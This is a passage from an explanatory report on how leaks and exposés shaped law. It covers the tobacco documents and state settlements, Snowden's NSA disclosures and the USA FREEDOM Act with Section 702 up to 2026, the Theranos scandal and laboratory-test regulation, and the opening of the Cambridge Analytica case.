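Minnesota obtained about 9,000 times as many pages as the 4,000 that Williams leaked. The companies had already produced 1.7 million pages in smokers' lawsuits during the 1980s. Walburn recalls that in 1994 many lawyers thought the leaked papers were enough, while her team suspected that the best ones were still hidden. Most of the evidence Minnesota relied on came from other sources, and the leak probably mattered most as proof that such papers existed, which made it harder for the companies to present the states' demands as a fishing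 expedition.

### A bill fails and the states settle

By 1997 the companies were ready to bargain. In March, Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the others and admitted in a settlement with several states that smoking was addictive. On June 20 the other large companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national deal. The companies would pay $369 billion over 25 years, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *Cornered*, Peter Pringle's book about the lawsuits. They would also accept some FDA regulation and limits on advertising. In return, smokers would lose the right to bring class actions or seek punitive damages for the companies' past conduct.

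Only Congress could take away smokers' right to sue, so the deal needed a statute. At the first hearing, several senators were angry that tobacco executives still would not admit that their products were addictive, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag* reported. Health campaigners disagreed about whether regulation was worth giving the companies legal protection. John McCain's Senate bill raised the payments to more than $500 billion and removed most of that protection. The companies withdrew their support and spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase. On June 17, 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died.

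The New York Review of Books argued that the bill made sense only as the work of trial lawyers, who stood to earn enormous fees. But many public health experts came to see its failure as a missed opportunity, according to Blackwell's synopsis of a book by the campaigner Michael Pertschuk. The documents had made the companies so unpopular that senators did not want to be seen protecting them from lawsuits, but without that protection the companies had no reason to support the bill.

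The states could settle their own claims without Congress. On November 23, 1998, 46 of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies. The other four, including Minnesota, had already settled for a total of about $36 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*.

| | National deal, June 1997 | Master Settlement Agreement, November 1998 |
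|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $369 billion | At least $206 billion, with payments continuing afterwards |
| Marketing | Wide limits on advertising | No billboards, transit advertisements, cartoons or targeting of under-18s; limits on branded merchandise |
| FDA authority | Yes, with restrictions | None |
| Smokers' lawsuits | No class actions or punitive damages for past conduct | Unaffected |
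| Needed Congress | Yes | No |

The companies also had to close the Tobacco Institute, pay for a national anti-smoking foundation and keep releasing documents. Some of the terms went beyond what a state could have imposed by law. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down Massachusetts's restrictions on outdoor cigarette advertising because the federal labelling law left such rules to Congress, but the companies had already accepted a stricter ban by contract.

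### The racketeering judgment

The federal government sued the companies in 1999. The next year Gladys Kessler, the federal judge in Washington hearing the case (no relation to the FDA's David Kessler), threw out the government's claim for medical costs. She let the suit continue under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, which Congress wrote with organised crime in mind but which also covers long-running fraud. The government now had to prove that the companies had acted together to deceive the public over many years, and it could use the Minnesota archive as evidence.

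On August 17, 2006, Kessler ruled against every major tobacco company except Liggett in an opinion of nearly 1,700 pages. She wrote that they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than fifty years, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court had already barred her from making them give up past profits, of which the government had wanted $280 billion, so she could only order measures against future fraud. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", extended the release of documents for 15 years, and ordered the companies to publish corrections. Another appeals court panel upheld most of the ruling in 2009, in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*. The corrections did not run in newspapers and on television until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *10 appalling tobacco facts*.

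### Congress acts last

The leaked papers had also strengthened David Kessler's attempt to regulate cigarettes without a new law. The drug statute covers products that a manufacturer intends to affect the functions of the body, so the FDA had to show what the companies intended. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995), another of the medical journal's articles, found that intention in Brown & Williamson's papers. In 1969, the Philip Morris scientist William Dunn had warned colleagues that calling smoke a drug had "dangerous FDA implications".

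In 1996 the FDA declared nicotine a drug and issued rules on selling and advertising cigarettes to minors. Brown & Williamson and other companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes came under the drug law, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe. It also cited the tobacco laws Congress had passed since 1965, including weak labelling laws, as evidence that Congress expected cigarettes to stay on sale and had not meant to give the agency this power.

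The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of June 2009 gave the FDA authority to set standards for cigarettes, review new products and require lists of ingredients. The act revived the 1996 rules largely unchanged and banned sweet and fruit flavours, but not menthol. It forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes or cut their nicotine to zero.

By the time the act passed, fifteen years after the leak, Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency, and Philip Morris supported the bill. Its competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would protect the bestselling brand. As with meat inspection in 1906, the largest firm could live comfortably with regulation. Still, the act's text cites Gladys Kessler's findings about marketing to young people, which she based largely on the companies' own documents. The papers thus reached Congress through a court that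 had tested and officially confirmed them.

### Prices, marketing and the money

The companies passed the cost of the settlements on to smokers. In Minnesota the average price of a pack rose by 76 cents in 1999, according to *The 20-year impact of tobacco price and tobacco control expenditure increases*. *The association between smoking behaviors and prices and taxes per cigarette pack* found that, nationwide from 2000 to 2019, a $1 increase was associated with a fall of about half a percentage point in the share of people who smoke. At that rate, smoking in Minnesota would have fallen by only about 0.4 points. The real effect was probably larger, because 76 cents was a much bigger part of the price in 1999 than in later years.

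The companies shifted their marketing money, mostly to discounts that offset part of the price increase. They spent $6.7 billion on cigarette marketing in 1998 and $15.1 billion in 2003, by Federal Trade Commission figures. In 2019 payments to retailers and wholesalers to lower prices made up 93.4 per cent of that year's spending, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*.

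Smoking among high school students fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 22 per cent in 2003. Among adults it fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to 13.7 per cent in 2018. *Harmful Marketing* attributes the adult decline to taxes, public education, help for people trying to quit, and the settlement's limits on advertising. But the adult rate had already dropped to about 24 per cent by 1998, so more than half of the decline came before the settlement. *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that other tobacco policies arrived at around the same time. The settlement probably sped up the decline among teenagers, who are sensitive to price, but nobody has cleanly separated its effect from those of other factors.

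The states had sued to recover the cost of treating smokers, but the settlement did not specify how they should spend the money. Between 2000 and 2005 they set aside about 3.5 per cent of it for tobacco control and more than 20 per cent for covering budget shortfalls, according to the Government Accountability Office. The Minnesota Historical Society's *State of Minnesota et al. v. Philip Morris et al* (2018) reports that Minnesota spent large parts of its payments on anti-tobacco work and health care, though in 2003 its legislature emptied the funds it had set up for those purposes to close a deficit. That year New York sold bonds backed by its future payments and put $4.2 billion into its general budget. The annual payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, so investors in such bonds depended on Americans continuing to smoke.

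## Snowden's disclosures and the USA FREEDOM Act

Merrell Williams and Jeffrey Wigand exposed private companies, and public officials took what they revealed to court, but Edward Snowden exposed the government. In 2013 Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. agency that intercepts communications, gave journalists thousands of its secret files. The files described two large programmes, one for telephone records and one for internet messages. Congress ended the telephone programme with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. The act left the internet programme almost unchanged, and the number of people targeted under that programme has nearly quadrupled since the leaks.

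### What Snowden revealed

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to rule on government requests to spy inside the United States. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls, including domestic calls. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) explains that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' calls and that the court renewed its approval about every ninety days. The legal basis was Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that every record was relevant because analysts needed the whole set to find the few that mattered.

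A call record contains the date, time and length of a call and the numbers involved, but not the conversation. NSA analysts started with a number they suspected of links to terrorism, looked up every number it had been in contact with, then those numbers' contacts, and then the contacts of those contacts. The board calculated that if every phone has 75 contacts, the second step reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000.

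A day later the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* described PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails and other messages from companies such as Google and Facebook. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, allows this when the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. The NSA also collects messages that Americans send to a target.

Reporters had come close to both stories before. In December 2005 the *New York Times* revealed that the NSA was listening to some international calls without warrants, and Congress responded with legislation, including Section 702, that made much of that spying legal. In 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA was building a database of domestic calls, but the government would not confirm it. Snowden supplied a signed court order, which the government could hardly deny.

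Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the tobacco executives about nicotine in 1994, sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. He had known about the phone records for years, but secrecy rules prevented him from telling anyone. In March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," then added, "Not wittingly." He later apologised. According to *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* (Landau and Lubin, 2020), intelligence officials had largely not expected the public to react so strongly.

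### Confirmation and the question of value

The government confirmed both programmes soon after the first articles, so the dispute moved to whether they were lawful and useful. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said they had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. Under questioning that October, he conceded that only 13 had any connection to the United States and that the phone records had been important in one or perhaps two.

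President Obama appointed five outsiders, among them a former deputy director of the CIA, to the President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), made 46 recommendations. The group found that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks and that investigators could have obtained what they needed with ordinary court orders.

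The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism powers, went further in January 2014. The board had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its chairman took office a week before the first article appeared. It concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The board had seen classified files and let the agencies correct factual errors in its draft account of the programme's effectiveness, but it could not identify any threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference. In seven years the records had arguably helped to identify only one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

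The leak also made it easier to challenge the programme in court. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer of the Verizon subsidiary named in the leaked order, so it could show that the NSA had its records. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled in its favour, holding that Congress could not have meant the word "relevant" in Section 215 to cover every call in the country. The judges did not order the NSA to stop collecting the records, since the section was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating what to do.

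### The deadline

Congress passed Section 215 in 2001 with a sunset date, on which the provision would expire unless renewed. In 2011, Congress moved that date to June 1, 2015.

Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, a chief author of the Patriot Act, introduced the USA FREEDOM Act in October 2013. In November 2014, more than six months before Section 215 was due to expire, the bill fell two votes short of the 60 it needed to proceed in the Senate. In May 2015 the House passed a new version by 338 votes to 88. The Senate's leader, Mitch McConnell, wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged, but he lacked the votes, and Senator Rand Paul blocked a short extension. The power lapsed at midnight on May 31. Two days later the Senate passed the House bill by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

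Opponents of a reform can usually block it by doing nothing, but Section 215 had a sunset date. If Congress did not act, the whole power would lapse, so McConnell had to choose between a weaker Section 215 and none. The date also forced Congress to return to the question almost two years after the leaks, when public interest would normally have been fading. Snowden had no part in choosing the date, and without it the bill might well have failed a second time.

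### What the act did

The act banned bulk collection under Section 215. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA needed the court's approval for each search term, such as a phone number, after showing reasonable suspicion of a link to international terrorism. It could then obtain records up to two steps away from that number. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes this new power as a concession to win the intelligence agencies' support.

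The USA FREEDOM Act also required officials to publish or summarise the secret court's most important rulings, and it allowed outside lawyers to argue against the government in some cases. Until then the judges had usually heard only the government's side.

Section 702 survived with small changes, and the act did not touch the NSA's spying abroad under presidential order. One reason was that official reviews had been much less critical of Section 702 than of the bulk collection of phone records. In July 2014 the oversight board found that the core of the Section 702 programme was lawful and that the intelligence it produced was valuable. A programme aimed at foreigners is also easier to defend to voters.

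### How the replacement failed

Under the new system, the government still collected 151 million records from 42 targets in 2016 and 534 million from 40 targets in 2017, according to its annual reports. The trade publication FCW reported that in 2018 the government collected more than 434 million by targeting 11 people, though some were duplicates. That is an average of about 39 million per target.

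In June 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting every record it had collected under the act, because phone companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. One wrong phone number at the first step could bring in many wrong records at the second. The agency suspended the programme in early 2019, citing its limited intelligence value, its cost and the difficulty of keeping the data accurate and lawful.

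The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the programme in 2020 and put its cost at more than $100 million over three years. In that time the NSA issued 15 intelligence reports that drew on the records, only two of which gave the FBI new information (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). After one, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

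Section 215 was now due to expire in December 2019, but Congress extended it to March 15, 2020. The House and Senate then passed different renewals, President Trump threatened a veto, and the House gave up. The power expired, and the NSA lost the authority for a programme it had already abandoned. The NSA's decision to abandon it supports the reviewers of 2013 and 2014, who had doubted that the records were worth collecting. It also suggests that the agencies lost little from the reform, which probably helps explain why they accepted it.

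### Section 702 after 2015

Congress had set a new expiry date each time it renewed Section 702, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The main dispute has been over the FBI's power to search the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie. The renewal that followed wrote tighter rules for FBI searches into law, and House Intelligence Committee Democrats count more than 50 reforms in it. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, testified that the renewal also let the government compel help from a "dizzying range" of American companies and organisations.

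The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), though Goitein warns that the true number may be much higher because the bureau failed to log them all. The number of Section 702 targets the government reported rose from about 89,000 in 2013 to 349,823 in 2025.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years. In April 2026 Congress passed two short extensions, the second until June 12. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts how the House voted for a three-year renewal and the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting intelligence director, and Democrats would not support even a brief extension while he held the job. On June 11 the House rejected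 such an extension by 218 to 198, and Section 702 expired the next day.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders the court has already issued stay in force until they expire. The court had approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies can continue until March 17, 2027. Jay Clayton, the new intelligence director, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in collection. In 2015, by contrast, the NSA had to shut down its phone programme on the night Section 215 expired, and Congress acted within two days. The 2026 deadline created far less pressure to act because collection could continue.

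The court's March ruling reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the 2024 law requires. Officials had until September 13 to publish the ruling or a summary, but by late October they had done neither, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The duty to publish began with the 2015 act, and it is of limited use if an administration can ignore it.

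By early December 2026 Congress had still not renewed the law. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived in January because he expected the incoming Democratic majority to insist on "a very different 702", as Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. Wyden told Sledge (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform, as quoted in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Some senators hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but that bill was in trouble over the Iran war and its cost, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026).

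### Encryption and the European courts

Technology companies reacted faster than Congress. In October 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were tapping the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres abroad. Google had already begun encrypting its links and hurried to finish. In 2014 Apple began encrypting iPhones so that even Apple could not unlock them. By April 2016 WhatsApp had end-to-end encryption for all its billion users, which meant that only the sender and recipient could read a message. Clapper complained that month that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Companies had planned some of this before 2013, but the leaks gave them a commercial reason to hurry, since foreign customers now had grounds to distrust them. Encryption protects the content of messages, but the companies can still hand over account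 details and connection records.

European judges objected to surveillance under Section 702. In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data regulator that Facebook was sending his data to a country where the NSA could read it. His case reached the European Union's highest court, which in October 2015 struck down Safe Harbour, the arrangement under which thousands of companies sent personal data to the United States. In July 2020 the court struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, ruling that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court. Ireland's regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing to transfer data to the United States.

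These rulings threatened American companies' business in Europe, much as the meat scandal had threatened the packers' exports in 1906. In 2022 President Biden ordered the agencies to limit their spying to what was necessary and proportionate and created a body to hear foreigners' complaints. The European Commission approved a third arrangement on that basis, and a lower EU court upheld it in September 2025. Congress has mostly argued about Americans' privacy, and the warrant requirement that reformers want would protect only Americans. A president can revoke Biden's order without Congress's approval.

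### Costs and benefits

The government's case against Snowden rests largely on files unrelated to Americans' privacy. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee reported unanimously that he had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes, and had caused "tremendous damage" to national security. Officials said terrorists had changed how they communicated after reading the coverage. The committee published few examples, and the formal damage assessments remain secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim of damage. The journalist Barton Gellman, who received some of the files, disputed several of the committee's statements about Snowden's life and career. Snowden says he gave all the documents to journalists and took none to Russia.

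The committee also said he should have complained through official channels. But the secret court had approved both programmes and the intelligence committees knew about them, so he would have been complaining to people who had already accepted them. Insiders who object to lawful practices, including some at AI companies, often face the same problem.

Snowden's defenders point to the appeals court's ruling, the 2015 act and the public debate, which probably would not have happened when they did without him. Some officials partly agree. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate but should still stand trial. Clapper said in 2014 that the government should have told the public about the phone records from the start. In 2020, in the case of the San Diego taxi driver,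 a second federal appeals court ruled that the phone programme had been illegal and credited Snowden with making it public. But it upheld the driver's conviction because it found that the phone records had not tainted the evidence against him.

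## The Theranos exposé and the gap it left in laboratory regulation

Congress replaced the NSA's phone programme in 2015 partly because the old law was about to expire, but the rules for medical laboratories had no expiry date. That October, John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos, a celebrated blood-testing company, ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Within three years Theranos had shut down and its two leaders faced criminal charges. Federal law still has the gap that let the company sell unreviewed tests.

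### What Theranos sold

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 while a student at Stanford. She said its technology could test accurately for conditions such as cancer and diabetes with a few drops of blood. The company raised $945 million and reached a valuation of $9 billion, according to Duffy and Gold's *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison* (2026). Its board included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. In 2013 it began testing the public's blood through Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona.

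Manufacturers sell many medical tests to laboratories as kits, which the FDA can review before they go on sale. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. Examples include most newborn screening and genomic tests for cancer, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had long claimed authority over these tests as medical devices but had mostly chosen not to use it, because the early ones were usually simple and served a hospital's own patients. Theranos drew blood in dozens of shops but sent the samples to its own laboratories, so it could use the same exemption.

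A separate federal programme, run by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) under a 1988 law, checks laboratories' staff, quality control and results on samples of known content. It does not review new tests before patients get them. Congress passed the law within about a year of a 1987 exposé in which Walt Bogdanich, also of the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that careless laboratories were misreading Pap smears and missing cervical cancers.

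### The complaints and the articles

Tyler Shultz, the board member's grandson, and Erika Cheung, a recent graduate, worked in the Theranos laboratories. They saw the company's own machine, the Edison, fail quality checks. They also learned that Theranos ran the samples of known content on standard commercial machines while it used the Edison for some patients. A laboratory must run these samples in the same way as patients' samples.

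In March 2014 Shultz described this practice to New York State's laboratory regulator under a false name, and an official replied that it would break state and federal rules. He then took his concerns to Holmes, whose deputy, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, sent an insulting reply. Both Shultz and Cheung left that spring. Like insiders in many industries, Shultz later faced pressure from the company's lawyers, and his parents spent more than $400,000 defending him.

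Cheung wrote to CMS in September 2015, and inspectors arrived within days. Carreyrou had been working on the story for months, with Shultz as one of his confidential sources, and published his first article in mid-October. He reported that at the end of 2014 Theranos had used the Edison for only 15 of the more than 200 tests it offered. The company called the article "factually and scientifically erroneous". Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned the *Journal*, had invested $125 million in Theranos, but he refused Holmes's requests to stop the story.

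Because the inspection had already begun, official confirmation took only three months. In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that practices at its California laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". The most serious problem was with a clotting test that doctors use to set doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Theranos later voided two years of results from the Edison, affecting tens of thousands of patients, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Theranos Problem Congress Must Still Solve* (2022). In July 2016 CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. The company closed its laboratories that autumn.

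Cheung's complaint, rather than the *Journal*'s reporting, seems to have set off the inspection that did the most damage to Theranos. Carreyrou's articles made it hard for CMS to settle the matter quietly and warned patients, Walgreens and investors long before the inspectors finished. Neither the complaint nor the articles would have achieved as much alone.

### The prosecutions

In March 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices investment fraud, sued Theranos, Holmes and Balwani for deceiving investors. Holmes settled without admitting wrongdoing. She paid $500,000, gave up control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company. Prosecutors charged her and Balwani with wire fraud and conspiracy that June, and Theranos dissolved in September.

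In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts concerning investors, three of which covered wire transfers totalling more than $140 million, according to Fox Business' *Disgraced Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump to commute sentence*. The jury acquitted her on the four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. Six months later a different jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 11 years and 3 months and Balwani to nearly 13 years.

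An appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025, along with an order to repay $452 million. That money will go to 14 victims, mostly investors, and none of it to patients. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes has asked President Trump to commute her sentence. The judge cut it by a year in March 2026 after the sentencing guidelines changed, and she is due to enter a halfway house in August 2027 and finish her sentence in February 2030 (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house*).

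### The VALID Act

In 2014, before the scandal broke, the FDA drafted a plan to start reviewing laboratory-developed tests, beginning with the riskiest. It shelved the plan in November 2016, days after Trump's first election and thirteen months after Carreyrou's first article, saying it wanted to give Congress and the new administration time to find a solution.

In Congress, members of both parties sponsored the VALID Act, which would have put kits and laboratory-developed tests under one system, with FDA review for high-risk tests and much lighter treatment for the rest. Most existing tests could have stayed in use. The FDA supported the bill, as did the medical device makers' trade association, whose members already had to submit their kits for review.

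In 2022 senators put the VALID Act into a larger bill renewing the fees that companies pay the FDA, which Congress had to pass, but the final version left the act out. *Advamed says FDA may act on LDT regulation if VALID Act fails* (McCarty, 2022) reported that Scott Whitaker, the head of the device makers' association, had warned that the FDA might write its own rule if Congress did not act by the end of the year. Supporters tried again with the year-end spending bill, but legislators dropped the act in the final weeks. Undark's *For a Host of Vital Lab Tests, No FDA Oversight Exists* (2023) attributes the act's momentum partly to Theranos and partly to the coronavirus pandemic. Laboratory trade groups and pathologists at academic hospitals had pressed Congress to back off, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories.

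### The FDA's rule and the court

The FDA proposed its own rule in October 2023. *The End of a Long and Winding Road* (Gibbs and Mullen, 2024) noted that the agency received more than 6,500 comments and finished the rule less than five months after the comment period closed. The final rule, published on May 6, 2024, added a few words to a definition so that tests counted as devices even when the manufacturer was a laboratory. The agency planned to phase in its requirements over four years. It exempted tests already on the market from much of the burden, which Pink Sheet's *It's Official* called broader relief than expected. Academic hospitals received no general exemption.

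Two laboratory associations sued, and on March 31, 2025, five weeks before the first requirements were due to take effect, Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court in eastern Texas struck down the whole rule. He held that the device law covers physical products and that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service. He also reasoned that Congress had dealt with laboratories separately in 1988 and had given CMS the job of regulating them. The Supreme Court had likewise relied on other statutes in the tobacco case of 2000, when it held that Congress had not given the FDA the power it claimed.

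The FDA did not appeal. On September 19, 2025, it restored the old definition, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reports. The court's decision left the agency in a weaker position than before the scandal, because in 2015 it could still claim an unused power over these tests, and now a federal court had ruled that the power did not exist.

### The laboratories' case

AABB, an association of blood banks and transfusion specialists, had opposed the rule, saying that it would burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care. These objections have some force. Hospital laboratories develop many tests because no company sells a kit, often for diseases too rare to be profitable. A laboratory that runs a test for a few dozen patients a year cannot spread the cost of an FDA application over many sales, so it may stop offering the test. Laboratories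 also adjust their tests as research advances, and patients would have to wait if each important change needed approval.

The coronavirus pandemic showed how requiring FDA authorisation could delay testing. In February 2020 the government's own test was faulty, and the FDA's emergency rules required other laboratories to get authorisation before using theirs. University laboratories with tests ready had to wait while the virus spread, until the agency relaxed the requirement at the end of the month.

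The laboratories could also fairly argue that they were different from Theranos. Theranos had broken the existing rules and lied about it, and a reviewer who relied on a company's own data might have been fooled too. Hospital pathologists, by contrast, work alongside the doctors who order the tests and hear from them when a result makes no sense.

But the FDA also drew evidence from the pandemic. It examined 125 early applications from laboratories for coronavirus tests and found problems with the design or validation of 82. The legal category also extends beyond hospital tests. At least half of pregnant Americans receive prenatal screenings in this category, according to Undark, and an expert described that market as an unregulated "Wild West". Companies sell these screenings nationally to patients whose doctors never meet the people running the test. The laboratories therefore have a strong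 argument against treating a hospital's test for a rare disease like a mass-market kit, but a weak one against any review of high-risk tests sold across the country. The VALID Act tried to make roughly that distinction.

### Why the scandal did not close the gap

Holmes had appeared on magazine covers as a young genius before the exposé, and the fraud then inspired books, films and podcasts about her. In these accounts the weakness in laboratory law was at most a detail. A public that sees a scandal as one person's deceit may feel that a prison sentence has settled the matter. Days after Holmes's conviction, Pew Charitable Trusts, which lobbied for the VALID Act, complained that although Theranos's leaders had answered for their conduct, the loophole "remains wide open".

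Punishing an individual can thus relieve the pressure for a rule, but the timing complicates this idea, because Congress came closest to passing the VALID Act in 2022, the year juries convicted both defendants and the judge sentenced them. The trials put Theranos back in the news and gave campaigners a reason to write about the bill. If punishment did weaken the case for reform, it was probably by giving legislators an easy answer when asked what they had done about Theranos.

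Existing law had also worked in the end. Almost everything Theranos did wrong was already illegal, whereas the meat inquiry of 1906 had shown Congress exactly which power the inspectors lacked. Even the FDA had some power over the company. In 2015 it declared Theranos's tiny blood-collection tube an unapproved device, and the company stopped using it for all but one test. But this was two years after Theranos began testing the public. STAT's *Congress has a chance to close the FDA's Theranos loophole* suggests that regulators might have stopped the company earlier if Congress had closed the loophole. That is probably right, because Theranos would have had to show the FDA evidence for each high-risk test before selling it, and it only ever got one test cleared.

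The verdict against Holmes focused the story even more on money. People who want to protect investors ask for stricter securities law, which doesn't govern how laboratories validate blood tests. Balwani's jury did find that he had defrauded patients, but few people seem to have noticed. Even Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Must Close the Theranos Lab Test Loophole* (2022), which argues for protecting patients, says that both were convicted for lying to investors. Patients had testified about frightening errors, including one who had wrongly believed she was miscarrying because of Theranos's results. But nobody documented a group of deaths or injuries comparable to the missed cancers of 1987.

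The laboratories' opposition probably mattered most. By 2022 the VALID Act had sponsors in both parties, the FDA's backing and an industry lobby in favour, but it still failed. Theranos no longer existed, so the cost of a new law would have fallen on hospitals and universities that had done nothing wrong, many of them in the home districts of members of Congress. The laboratories also needed only to prevent a vote. After the FDA issued its own, stricter rule, laboratory professionals began to see the Act as the lesser of two evils, according to Dark Daily. That gave them a reason to bargain until Judge Jordan struck down the rule.

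The meatpackers dropped their opposition to regulation in 1906 because customers had stopped buying meat even from the cleaner plants. Theranos's disgrace did not damage trust in other laboratories in the same way. Patients rarely choose which laboratory tests their blood, and those who followed the case had learned to distrust Holmes, not their local hospital. The other laboratories lost no business, so they did not need the FDA's approval to win it back.

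## Cambridge Analytica and privacy law

In March 2018, two newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, had taken the data of about 50 million Facebook users without their consent. Two major privacy laws soon followed, but work on both had begun before the reports. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, took effect ten weeks after the reports. In June 2018, California passed the first general privacy law in any U.S. state, which campaigners had proposed in 2017. Congress, where politicians were loudest in demanding a law, has not passed a general privacy law.

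### How a quiz reached 87 million people

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app for his own studies in November 2013. At the time, Facebook let an app collect data about the app's users and their friends, unless the friends had changed a setting to prevent it. Cambridge Analytica approached Kogan two months later. Robert Mercer, a wealthy Republican donor, had invested $15 million in the firm, which promised to identify voters' personalities but lacked the data to do it, according to The New Daily's *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018), a reprint of the *New York Times* report.

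The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2019) described what happened next in a complaint against Facebook. Kogan's company hired a survey firm, which paid about 270,000 people to install the app and take a standard personality test. The app collected names, birth dates, locations and "liked" pages from these people and their friends. Kogan worked out which likes went with which test scores, then predicted the friends' personalities from their likes. He matched the results to Cambridge Analytica's voter records. By the end of May 2015, Cambridge Analytica had data on about 30 million Americans.

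Facebook estimated that the app collected data about up to 87 million people worldwide. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), which enforces British data protection law, estimated that about 300,000 people used the app. On those figures, each user exposed the data of about 290 other people on average.

Facebook's rules allowed Kogan to collect all this but not to sell it. In April 2014 the company announced that it would stop apps from collecting friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan asked for more time, and Facebook refused but left his app running. He signed his contract with Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, a month after the refusal.

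When the story broke, Facebook protested that nobody had hacked its systems or stolen a password. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog replied in *Click by click, drowning in data, we Internet 'users' are being used* that the system had worked as its designers intended, and that this was the problem. Thousands of other apps had collected friends' data in the same way without breaking any rule.

### Why the first report had little effect

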